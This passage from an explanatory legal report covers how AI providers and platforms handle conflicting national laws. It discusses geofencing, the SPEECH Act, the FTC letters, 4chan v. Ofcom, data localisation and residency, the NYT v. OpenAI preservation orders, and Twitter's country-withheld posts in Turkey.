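| They give opposite commands, each for users on its own territory | A chatbot draws maps, and India and Pakistan each penalise maps that depart from the official one, which shows Kashmir as its own | Yes, with a geofence |
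| Both cover the same user | An American order bars a foreign national in Paris from a model, and French law forbids refusing a service because of nationality | Only by closing the model to everyone there |
| One covers what the provider does worldwide | A court orders a chatbot to stop giving an answer anywhere, and another country requires the answer for its own users | No |

The June 2026 order against Anthropic would have let the company serve an American in a Paris office but not the Moroccan at the next desk, and a location check can't tell them apart. French criminal law punishes refusing someone a service because of their nationality, with few exceptions. A French court might have accepted the order as an excuse, but this was never tested because Anthropic switched the models off for everybody.

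In 2020 Google closed the YouTube account of Tsargrad, a Russian television channel whose owner was under American sanctions. A Moscow court ordered Google to restore the account and set a penalty that kept doubling. Geoblocking could not satisfy both countries, because American law forbade Google to serve Tsargrad anywhere. By October 2024 the total owed to Tsargrad and other Russian channels had reached about two undecillion roubles, a 2 followed by 36 zeros. In January 2025 the High Court in London barred three of the broadcasters from enforcing their judgments outside Russia.

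### How courts handle a true conflict

Comity gives judges a reason to hold back but no rule for when to do so. American courts have often tried to decide by balancing interests. They consider how closely the conduct is tied to each country, how important each rule is to the government that made it, and how badly the company would suffer by disobeying either one. In *Laker Airways v. Sabena* (1984), a federal appeals court complained that judges are poorly placed to weigh one government's interests against another's, and that courts that try rarely set aside their own country's law.

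A company can also argue foreign state compulsion, meaning that another government ordered it to do what it did. American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices and won a $147 million judgment after a jury trial in 2013. China's commerce ministry told the American courts that Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate their prices. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that judges should consider such a statement respectfully but need not accept it. In 2021 a federal appeals court in New York concluded that Chinese law had required the price-fixing and dismissed the case on comity grounds.

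The foreign order has to be real, and American antitrust agencies also expect the compelled conduct to be something the company could normally do entirely within the foreign state. If a Californian sued a Chinese AI company because its chatbot had hidden facts from her, the company could not easily claim that the Chinese government had forced it to, because China's rules for generative AI cover only services to the public in mainland China.

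Courts also generally refuse to enforce another country's public law, such as its rules on taxes, fines and official secrets. In 1988 the High Court of Australia refused to help the British government suppress *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer, because that would have meant protecting Britain's governmental interests. In the Yahoo! case, the same doctrine would have kept France from collecting its fine in California.

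Governments sometimes create a true conflict on purpose, with a blocking statute that forbids companies to obey a particular foreign law. The EU adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions, including the embargo on Cuba. Suppose a Spanish hotel chain asks the Irish subsidiary of an American AI company for a chatbot to run its hotel in Havana. The embargo binds foreign subsidiaries of American companies, so the subsidiary may not supply the chatbot unless a licence covers it. But the EU statute forbids the subsidiary to refuse on the basis of the embargo, so it cannot escape the conflict by stopping service, as companies usually can.

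In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice softened the statute in a case brought by Iran's Bank Melli, whose contracts Deutsche Telekom had cancelled. Telekom's group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The court held that a national judge must weigh the loss a company risks by defying American sanctions before forcing it to keep a customer. The judge may also consider whether the company asked the European Commission for permission to comply with them, as the statute allows.

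### The SPEECH Act

The American SPEECH Act of 2010 is a milder law. It stops American courts from enforcing certain foreign judgments, but it doesn't forbid companies to obey foreign law. Congress passed it after a Saudi businessman, Khalid bin Mahfouz, sued the American author Rachel Ehrenfeld for libel in London, where buyers had ordered 23 copies of her book. She did not defend the case, and the English court awarded damages.

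Under the SPEECH Act, an American court may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if an American court would also have found the defendant liable. The person trying to collect has to prove that one of these conditions is met. The defendant can also ask for a declaration that the judgment is unenforceable, without waiting for anyone to try to collect. In 2013 a federal appeals court used the act to protect a Mississippi blogger from a judgment that a Nova Scotia hotel had won against him.

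The act passed unanimously, according to the R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). People still dispute whether it contributed to Britain's 2013 libel reform, Allaire writes in *Wyoming’s GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come* (2026). The act does not protect money that a company holds abroad.

### The FTC's letters

The SPEECH Act covers only defamation, but the current dispute between the United States and Europe is about online safety laws. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The recipients included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms Not to Weaken Data Privacy* (2025).

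Ferguson relied on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. He argued that Americans do not expect a company to censor them to please a foreign government, so such censorship may deceive them, especially if the company doesn't prominently disclose the reason. He added that applying a country's requirements to consumers outside that country might also be unfair. He was particularly worried that companies would adopt "uniform policies across jurisdictions" for convenience, even where the foreign law did not require it. Skadden's *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025) also interprets the letters as a warning about undisclosed foreign rules applied in the United States.

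The theory has weaknesses. A company that openly tells its users it has one worldwide policy is hard to accuse of deception. The Supreme Court also said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choices about what to show in its feed are protected expression, so the government can't freely dictate them. The letters contained no accusations of violations and invited the companies to meetings.

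Even so, the letters give AI providers a reason to apply European bans only in Europe. Refusing a request everywhere used to be the safest response to such a ban, at least legally, but doing so for political speech now risks a dispute in Washington that geofencing would avoid. The geofencing also has to be accurate, since an American whose phone appears to be in London would get British rules.

Britain may have drawn a similar lesson about encrypted data. That August, American officials said Britain had dropped a demand for Apple to provide a "backdoor" into Americans' encrypted data, Claims Journal reported. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Britain had made a new demand, limited to British users.

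### 4chan v. Ofcom

4chan is an American message board known for anonymous and often offensive posts. In 2025 Ofcom demanded its risk assessment for illegal content and details of its worldwide revenue, and 4chan provided neither. That August, 4chan and the company behind another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C. Both said they had no operations in Britain, according to Court Watch's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Sue the UK Over Its Age Verification Law*. They argued that Ofcom had served its demands improperly by email and that the Online Safety Act violated their constitutional rights, as Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom Your Case Is Legally Void* explains.

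Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. Foreign governments and their agencies are normally immune from suits in American courts, and he found that regulating websites did not fall under the exception for commercial activity. He remarked that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide whether Ofcom had violated the First Amendment.

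4chan lost the case but may have got much of what it wanted. Contreras noted that Ofcom would probably have to go to an American court to collect. He also said that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties. These remarks do not bind other judges because he didn't need them for his decision. By then Ofcom had imposed £520,000 in new penalties on 4chan, including £450,000 for failing to check users' ages for pornography.

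On 20 October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point at which "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, quotes her in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the political site Guido Fawkes on the same hearing, which reported that companies had paid two of the eleven fines under the act, four of the fined sites had blocked British users, and three had changed nothing.

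4chan's dispute with Britain is not a true conflict of laws, though both sides sometimes speak as if it were. American law allows 4chan to operate without age checks but does not forbid it to check British visitors' ages or block them. The two countries disagree about whether Britain may punish an American company for doing neither. Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to make its own internet companies block the site, and says his client is prepared for that.

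### New shield laws

Byrne also wrote the GRANITE Act (Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion), a model law that would let American companies sue foreign regulators. Allaire says the model set damages at a minimum of $10 million per violation. Wyoming's version reduced this to $1 million or 10% of the company's annual American revenue, and left foreign governments' immunity in place, so it was doubtful that anyone could have collected. The state House passed the bill 46 to 12 in February 2026, but the Senate did not take it up, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026).

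Wyoming's legislators are working on a more modest draft for 2027, *Protected expression-limits on foreign judgments* (2026), which drops the damages and would bar state courts and officials from helping to enforce a foreign judgment that rests substantially on protected speech. The legislature's staff warn that this would leave ordinary state employees to decide difficult constitutional questions. A bill in the West Virginia Legislature takes a similar defensive approach and cites the SPEECH Act as its precedent. ALEC's *Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion* is a version for other states to copy.

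Two federal bills were before Congress in October 2026. The federal GRANITE Act would strip foreign states of immunity in these cases, but a company could win only a declaration that the foreign order is unenforceable. The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, prefers this to damages because it gives no one a financial incentive to sue. The HOMEFRONT Act would also bar extradition for breaking a foreign censorship law and let Americans sue the regulator, according to Congressman Davidson's office.

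None of these measures would forbid companies from obeying European law, so unlike a blocking statute, they would not create true conflicts. They would help small American sites more than large ones. Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*, points out that most large platforms have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, which the EU can still fine, and that the bill doesn't stop companies from changing their worldwide rules to keep European customers. The same is true of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have offices in Europe.

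It is also unclear whether an AI model's answers would count as protected speech under such laws. At an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

### How far AI laws reach

AI laws use different links to bring foreign companies under their rules.

| Law | What brings a foreign provider under it | Is blocking local users enough? |
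|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Putting a system or model on the EU market, or output that someone uses in the EU | Not always, because output can travel |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users | Usually |
| Texas' AI law (in force January 2026) | Doing business in Texas, or a product that Texas residents use | Not for a resident who is travelling |
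| California's companion chatbot law (in force January 2026) | Offering such a chatbot to a user in the state | Yes |

The EU clause on output is the hardest to handle with a geofence. Suppose a recruiter in Chicago uses an American tool to rank applicants for a job in Lyon. The user, the tool and the servers are all in the United States, but an employer in France uses the result. The article covers any output "used in the Union", while the recital, which guides interpretation, refers to output intended for use there. If courts follow the recital, a company won't be liable merely because a customer unexpectedly emailed a summary to Lisbon. A provider can forbid customers to use its output in the EU, but it has to trust them to comply, as Meta does with its Llama licence.

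South Korea's law sounds almost as far-reaching, but its penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country whom the government can contact.

These four laws do not conflict for any one user. They mostly require notices, labels, safety procedures and records, or ban practices that no other government requires. A Texan on holiday in Seoul may be under two laws at once, but her chatbot can tell her that it is an AI and label its pictures without breaking either. The laws add to a provider's costs, and one label may not satisfy every regulator. The conflicts for a single customer come from older kinds of law, as in the cases of the Havana hotel and the Moroccan in Paris.

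The American government has tried to create a clearer conflict, between federal and state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make a model alter truthful answers. He cited Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws.

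The FTC argument resembles the one in Ferguson's letters, but it would have more force against a state than against a foreign country, because the US Constitution makes federal law prevail when a company can't obey both federal and state law. No such rule exists between the United States and France. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so AI companies still have to obey state laws unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

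### What a provider can do

A provider can apply the strictest rule everywhere, as Microsoft did in 2018 when it extended the main rights in the EU's data-protection law to its consumer customers around the world. Nobody loses much when a company gives Americans the right to download their data. But when a provider applies the strictest speech rule everywhere, people in other countries lose answers that their own law allows. The approach can't work at all when one country requires what another forbids.

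Companies usually handle disputed borders by following different rules in different countries. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that Google Maps showed users in India all of Kashmir as part of India, and showed users elsewhere a dotted line to mark the dispute. This let Google avoid breaking Indian law without imposing India's map on everyone else. But two people planning a trek together, one in Delhi and one in London, would see different borders, and neither would know unless Google told them.

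Withdrawing is simplest for a company with few customers in the country. The four sites that blocked access from Britain after Ofcom fined them seem to have reached this conclusion. Complying is usually cheaper for a company with millions of users there, though large providers can still withhold a single product, as they have done in the EU.

Litigation is slow and may settle little. In the Equustek case, Google won a ruling in California against the Canadian order, but Canada kept its order in place. 4chan lost its suit without the court deciding the First Amendment question. A company can also ignore the foreign regulator, as three of the fined sites did.

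### The argument over borders online

Lawyers have argued about separate national rules since the 1990s. In *Law and Borders* (1996), David Johnson and David Post wrote that the internet was breaking the link between law and place. They argued that people crossing a border know they are coming under new rules, but a website is equally present everywhere, so its owner gets no such warning and no government has a better claim than the others to regulate it. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place whose users and operators would develop its rules.

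In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), which opens with the Yahoo! case, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued that governments control the internet through companies and people within their territory, and that this is often good because countries want different rules. Suppose two countries have 50 million people each, and 70% want a certain kind of answer banned in one and allowed in the other. Either rule, applied to both countries, would satisfy 50 million people, 35 million in one country and 15 million in the other. Separate rules would satisfy 70 million and leave 30 million under a rule they dislike. This calculation assumes that each law reflects what most people want, which may not be true in a dictatorship.

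Goldsmith argued in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) that a website owner need not fear every country's law, because a state can usually punish only those who have people or property within its reach. Ofcom's unpaid fines support his argument. Post replied in 2002 that scale makes the internet different from older kinds of trade, since a small site can reach forty countries on its first day without the lawyers a multinational can hire in each. This remains the best objection to separate rules. OpenAI can afford a filter for each country, but a chatbot start-up may have to choose between ignoring foreign laws and blocking most of the world.

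Later writers have mostly accepted that borders exist online and asked when a state may reach beyond its own. In *Solving the Internet Jurisdiction Puzzle* (2017), Dan Svantesson proposed replacing territory as the basis for jurisdiction with three requirements. The state must have a substantial connection to the matter and a legitimate interest in it, and its action must be reasonable when weighed against other interests. Britain would probably meet this test if it asked 4chan to check the ages of British visitors, but probably not if it asked for the same checks on Texans. Judges would still disagree about harder cases, because deciding what is reasonable requires the same balancing that the court in *Laker* distrusted.

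Jennifer Daskal worried in *Speech Across Borders* (2019) that worldwide removal orders could let the most censorious country set the rules for everyone. She thought an order's reach should depend on the material and on how much the countries disagree about it, rather than always stopping at the border. In *Borders and Bits* (2018), she pointed out that governments' conflicting demands leave much of the decision to the multinational companies that receive them. An AI company's lawyers may decide which country's rule a user gets, and no court will review that choice unless the company announces it or someone sues.

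## Laws that keep data inside the country

A company can more easily ignore a foreign government when it has no servers, staff or money in that government's country. Some states now require local servers through data localisation, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. techUK's *Mapping Data Localisation Measures* puts the 2021 count at 92 measures in 39 countries. *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures*, an OECD paper, counted 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023, more than two-thirds of which combined local storage with a ban on sending the data abroad. The Digital Cooperation Organization was still using the early-2023 count in March 2026 (DCO, 2026), so the current total is probably higher.

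| Kind of rule | What the company must do | What may leave | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy at home | Keep one copy in the country | Other copies | Russia's 2015 law, as companies understood it until 2025 |
| Conditions on transfer | Pass a test before sending data abroad | Whatever passes | The EU's data-protection law |
| Storage only at home | Store the data locally, and often process it there | Almost nothing | India's 2018 rule on payment records |

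Some countries, mostly OECD members, instead let companies store data anywhere as long as the authorities can access it, according to the Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade.

### The Russian, Chinese and European rules

President Putin signed Russia's law in July 2014, and it took effect in September 2015. It required companies collecting Russian citizens' personal data to record, store, update and retrieve it "using databases located in the territory of the Russian Federation". Since July 2025 the same article has instead banned these operations in databases abroad. Smakova (2025), in *From 01.07.2025 a Law Tightening the Requirements for The Localization*, points out that the ban does not list transfer, so a company could save a customer's details in Moscow and then send a copy to Dublin. But members of the Russian parliament have described the change as a complete ban on exports,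 and B1, in *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025), doubts whether foreign copies are still legally safe. The maximum fine for a repeat offence is 18 million roubles, roughly $225,000.

The Russian rule depends on citizenship, which most websites don't ask about. In 2015 the communications ministry suggested that a company unsure of its users' citizenship could treat everyone in Russia as a Russian citizen.

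China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 put a storage duty on operators of critical systems such as power, banking and telecoms. Article 40 of the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, translated in Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*, extended the duty to any company that handles more people's data than a limit set by the regulator. Such a company may send data abroad only if this is "indeed necessary", and normally only after a security assessment. Companies waited until 2022 for the details of that assessment, according to DigiChina's *Moving Data, Moving Target* (2024). In March 2024 the regulator relaxed the rules, which Hao (2024), in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, translates. For companies that do not run critical systems, they work like this:

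| People whose data the company has sent abroad since 1 January | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Up to 100,000, with nothing sensitive | Nothing |
| 100,000 to 1 million, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract with the recipient, or a certificate |
| 1 million or more, or sensitive data on at least 10,000 | A government security assessment, valid for three years |

Data sent abroad for hotel bookings, money transfers or managing a company's own staff is exempt. Chinese law counts data about health, finances and children under 14 as sensitive. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, so an AI service that sent its conversations abroad would probably reach the 10,000 limit for sensitive data long before the one million limit for other data.

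The EU restricts exports of personal data but does not require anyone to store data in Europe. CNPD's *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations* reproduces the GDPR chapter that sets the conditions. A company may send personal data to a country whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate. For other countries it needs safeguards, such as standard contract clauses, that give people rights they can enforce. Without either, it must rely on narrow exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. A company that meets none of these conditions can lose access to the market. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content because they sent German users' data to China without adequate protection.

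### From a local server to a chatbot's answers

Suppose a government dislikes what a foreign chatbot tells people about a separatist region. If the company has nothing in the country, the government can only block the service. Once a localisation law makes the company store its chats there, the company has to rent or buy servers, hire people or a partner to run them, and usually register a business. The government can then seize the machines, question the staff or suspend the licence, or threaten to do so until the chatbot's answers change, even if the threat has nothing to do with data.

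Chinese law contains most of these powers. Under the version in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), network operators must keep their logs for at least six months and help the police and security agencies. Messaging and publishing services must refuse service to anyone who does not prove their identity. The law's bans on content resemble those in China's rules for generative AI. According to *Mainland Law*, from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD), a company that breaks the personal-information law risks a fine of 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its annual turnover, and the authorities can also suspend its business or revoke its licences.

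Governments can also get this kind of hold on a company through its local employees. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. Where the companies kept their data made no difference. A localisation law matters more for companies that would otherwise have no presence in the country, which includes most AI start-ups.

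If a law also requires local processing, the provider has to put the model's weights, which are more valuable than the chats, on machines in the country. The provider can encrypt the weights and control who enters the building, but anyone who did copy them could run the model without its filters. So a provider could reasonably agree to store chats in a country and still refuse to run its best model there.

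### LinkedIn in Russia and iCloud in China

LinkedIn had about six million members in Russia but no office there when the regulator, Roskomnadzor, sued it in 2016 for keeping their data abroad. A Moscow court ruled against the company in August, its appeal failed in November, and Russian internet providers blocked the site a week later. LinkedIn did not move the data, and the site has stayed blocked.

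Russia used the law to block LinkedIn, which it couldn't otherwise punish, but the law gave it no influence over the company, which had nothing to lose in Russia except its members. Roskomnadzor's case did not concern what those members wrote. Russia also enforced the law selectively. Facebook and Twitter kept Russians' data abroad too, and in February 2020 a Moscow court fined them 4 million roubles each, about $63,000. Russia blocked them only after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and for other reasons.

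On 28 February 2018, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by a Chinese provincial government, took over the operation of Apple's iCloud storage service for customers whose account country was mainland China. Apple made the change to comply with China's rules. Reuters reported that the encryption keys moved to China as well. Until then, Chinese police seeking the contents of an account had to go through the American legal system.

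The New York Times examined the results in 2021, using Apple's statistics. In the three years before the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, Apple never gave the Chinese authorities the contents of an iCloud account, and it challenged 42 requests. In the three years after, it handed over contents in nine cases and challenged three requests. By comparison, American authorities obtained account contents in 10,781 cases between 2013 and mid-2020. Apple says it controls the keys and has never compromised its users' security, and the newspaper found no proof that officials had taken data without asking. But Chinese police no longer need an American judge's approval, and Apple's statistics would not include access that bypassed the company.

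China controls the output of public AI services by requiring them to register, whereas the iCloud transfer gave it no control over the output of Apple's software. OpenAI's models answer some requests on iPhones outside China, but in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use his company's AI on iPhones sold in China.

### What data residency covers

AI companies sell optional localisation to organisations that must obey such rules. With data residency, the provider stores a customer's content in a chosen region, and with inference residency it also runs the model there. The table is based on OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*.

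| What stays in the region | Where OpenAI offers it | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored chats, files and memories | Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the UK, the US, and the European Economic Area with Switzerland | New Enterprise and Education customers, and eligible developers |
| Stored content and the running of the model | The US, the UAE, and the European Economic Area with Switzerland | Eligible Enterprise and Education customers |

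People with free or personal subscriptions get neither. OpenAI is gradually offering smaller firms on its Business plan a choice of storage region, but it can still run the model in any country and keeps safety and abuse-monitoring data in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*. Even with inference residency, OpenAI may extract the text of an uploaded PDF, check a login or route a request in another country. Web searches and connected apps follow the rules of the companies that provide them.

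Inference residency also affects which models and features customers get. In the UAE, customers who choose it get only two older models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and can't generate images. An office in Abu Dhabi that keeps its data in the country therefore has a weaker ChatGPT than an office in Paris that does the same.

Local processing is expensive because a provider can't use idle machines in other regions. Suppose three regions are eight hours apart, and each needs 100 machines for its eight busy hours and 20 for the rest of the day. Three separate systems would need 300 machines in total, while a shared one would need 140, because one region is always busy (100) while the other two are quiet (20 each). That may be why OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but processing in three.

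A government may be able to demand data stored in another country. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a company subject to American jurisdiction that receives a valid warrant must hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

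### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models and for letting ChatGPT reproduce them. The Times and other publishers wanted OpenAI to stop deleting conversations because they suspected people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete the evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep everything but asked whether it could set aside the chats users had deleted. OpenAI made no commitment. On 13 May she ordered it to keep every output log it would otherwise delete, even where "numerous privacy laws and regulations" required deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

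OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers had no evidence for their theory and had implicitly admitted that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. But OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations, and 0.006% of ten billion is 600,000. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June, calling the suspicion about deletions a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

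The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and the API. It made no exception for data that OpenAI stored outside the United States. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it did exempt Enterprise and Education accounts, and developers whose contracts stopped OpenAI from keeping any logs.

Article 17 of the GDPR normally lets Europeans make a company erase their data, so European law could require OpenAI to delete a chat that a New York court had ordered it to keep. The law firm Kennedys sees no way to satisfy both. Its *OpenAI and the cross-border data dilemma* (2025) notes that Article 17 lets a company keep data it needs for legal claims, but that European regulators haven't settled whether lawsuits abroad count. It also notes that the court did not analyze comity in detail.

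Kennedys also relies on Article 48, under which a foreign court's order to "transfer or disclose" personal data has force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. This part of its argument is weaker, because Wang's order only told OpenAI to keep the data. Article 48 also leaves other grounds for transfer available, including Article 49's exception for transfers necessary for legal claims. That exception might cover a few relevant chats, but it would be hard to apply to millions of strangers' conversations with a chatbot.

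OpenAI obeyed the American court's order to preserve chats. The publishers later agreed to end that duty from 26 September 2025, in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI would keep the chats it had already saved, except those from requests "originating from within" the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The exception depended on where the user was, so OpenAI could drop a chat that an American tourist had deleted in Paris, but not one that a French student had deleted in Boston. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to a list of websites, some of them Spanish, wherever the requests came from.

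In January 2026 Stein upheld a second order by Wang, which went beyond storage and required OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations, a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that Wang considered sufficient: a sample of 20 million instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the lawyers may use the chats. Removing names still leaves indirect clues in what people write. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) mentions no exclusion for Europeans, and answers a question about the GDPR by saying that the company must follow the law. OpenAI has since complied with the order.

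### Does localisation protect users?

Governments defend localisation mainly as protection from foreign spying, an argument that became popular after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. Russia presented its law as a way to give citizens more control over their data and as a security measure during the Ukraine crisis, according to Cooley's *New Russian Law Will Require Personal Data of Russian Citizens*. But under the CLOUD Act, an American judge can order an American provider to hand over data even if the server is in Frankfurt. In *Data Nationalism* (2015), the legal scholars Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê wrote that American agencies face fewer legal limits when they spy on machines abroad than on machines at home.

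Local storage protects people from foreign courts much better when the company is local too. If a German hospital runs a downloaded model on its own computers, an American court has no American provider it can order to hand over the data. The German state can reach the data, which is a good tradeoff for someone who trusts German judges. The same arrangement is dangerous for someone who mainly fears their own government.

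The argument about local remedies is stronger. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that foreign police who requested American-held evidence through official treaties waited about ten months on average. Local storage can shorten that wait, but so can a law that guarantees access wherever the data is, or an agreement like the one that has let British police send orders directly to American companies since 2022. Ofcom had trouble collecting fines from 4chan because the site has no assets in Britain. A local representative with the money to pay would fix that without moving anyone's data.

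Businesses in payments, cloud computing and air travel told OECD researchers that localisation raised their expenses, made fraud and cyberattacks harder to prevent, and left them less able to cope with shocks. These companies would prefer fewer rules, but events in Ukraine support their last point. Ukrainian law required important state records to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed it days before the Russian invasion in February 2022. The government then copied its records to foreign clouds while missiles were hitting the cities where the servers stood.

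A 2025 OECD report, discussed in ITIF's *Data Flow, Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025), also estimated the economic effect, using a model of world trade. It estimated that world output would fall by about 4.5% if every country completely restricted data flows. Output would also fall, by about 1%, if every country abolished its rules on data flows, because people would trust online services less. Output was highest in the model when data could move freely with safeguards, which is closer to the EU's conditions on transfer than to a rule that keeps all data inside the country.

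## Minority users under their own state's rules

A government that can pressure a foreign provider through its local servers, staff or revenue can use that pressure against its own minorities. A geofenced rule made for Turkey applies to everyone in Turkey, including the Kurds whose politics the government wants to suppress. The errors that affect travellers and foreigners matter less here because the rule does most harm when it works as intended. More accurate location checks make the rule harder to evade.

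People in the targeted group also take the greatest risk when they get around the rule. A tourist in Istanbul can use a VPN or wait until she flies home, but a Kurdish teacher in Diyarbakır who connects through Frankfurt is still within reach of the Turkish police. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkish courts convicted thousands of people of belonging to the exiled preacher Fethullah Gülen's movement, largely because they had used an encrypted messaging app called ByLock. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey in one such case only in 2023.

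Social platforms have applied rules of this kind since 2012, and researchers have counted some of the results. Much of the evidence covers government critics as well as ethnic, religious or sexual minorities, because the same orders often affect both groups.

### How Twitter withheld posts in one country

Until January 2012, Twitter could comply with a national ban only by removing a post worldwide. Twitter (2012) then announced that it could withhold a post or an account in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. It promised not to filter posts in advance and to act only on legal requests it considered valid. Readers in that country saw a notice in place of the post. Twitter also tried to email the author, and it sent copies of the requests to Chilling Effects, a public archive of legal demands now called Lumen.

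Twitter guessed each reader's country from their IP address, but readers could correct the guess in their account settings or choose a false country. The Next Web, in *Worried about possible restrictions on Twitter?* (2012), published instructions within a day and suspected that Twitter had allowed this on purpose.

The trick still worked in 2015, when Tanash, Chen and colleagues tested it from the United States for *Known Unknowns*. A post that Twitter withheld in Turkey disappeared when they set the account's country to Turkey. It stayed visible when they connected through a computer in Turkey without changing the setting. A reader in Turkey could therefore see posts withheld there by choosing another country, without a VPN.

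According to X's *How to change your country settings*, changing the country setting no longer affects what the company withholds under local law, and X may use GPS or nearby mobile masts as well as the IP address to locate a reader. The teacher in Diyarbakır now needs at least a VPN to see withheld content.

### Turkey

Tanash and colleagues collected about 20 million posts and found that Twitter had withheld more than 250,000 in Turkey. Twitter itself reported 2,003 withheld posts for 2014. Part of the gap exists because Twitter apparently didn't count posts by accounts it had withheld entirely. The researchers had also searched outwards from users whom Twitter had already restricted, which raises their total. In a broader sample of 17 million posts from around Istanbul, Ankara and Izmir, Twitter had withheld 3,258, or about one in 5,200. None of those cities is in the mainly Kurdish south-east,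 so this sample may understate the effect on Kurds.

The largest collection of withheld posts, *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2021), covers 2012 to mid-2020. It draws on a 1% sample of all tweets and identifies 583,437 that Twitter had withheld somewhere, 98% of them in Turkey, Germany, France, India or Russia. Among users restricted in Turkey, the most common hashtags included Afrin, a Kurdish-held district of Syria that the Turkish army captured in 2018; YPG, the Kurdish militia that defended it; and Rojava, the wider Kurdish-run region. But only 99 different users wrote the most popular of these tags, so the list shows which subjects came up but not what share of the withheld material concerned them.

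Neither study gives the share that concerned Kurdish politics. The best figure comes from BuzzFeed News' *Here's Who's Been Blocked By Twitter's Country-Specific Censorship Program*, for which two Turkish reporters sorted 719 accounts that Twitter was withholding in Turkey in December 2017. They classed 386 (54%) as pro-Kurdish or linked to the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), 242 (34%) as supporters of Gülen and 58 (8%) as left-wing. They found no pro-government accounts.

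The 54% figure includes both accounts of the PKK, which the EU and the United States also list as a terrorist organisation, and those of Kurdish journalists and campaigners. A European court might well have allowed some of these accounts to be blocked. The list was incomplete because BuzzFeed News found accounts by following links between users. The absence of government supporters is harder to explain as a flaw in the sample. A Turkish law professor who reviewed the list thought it accurate.

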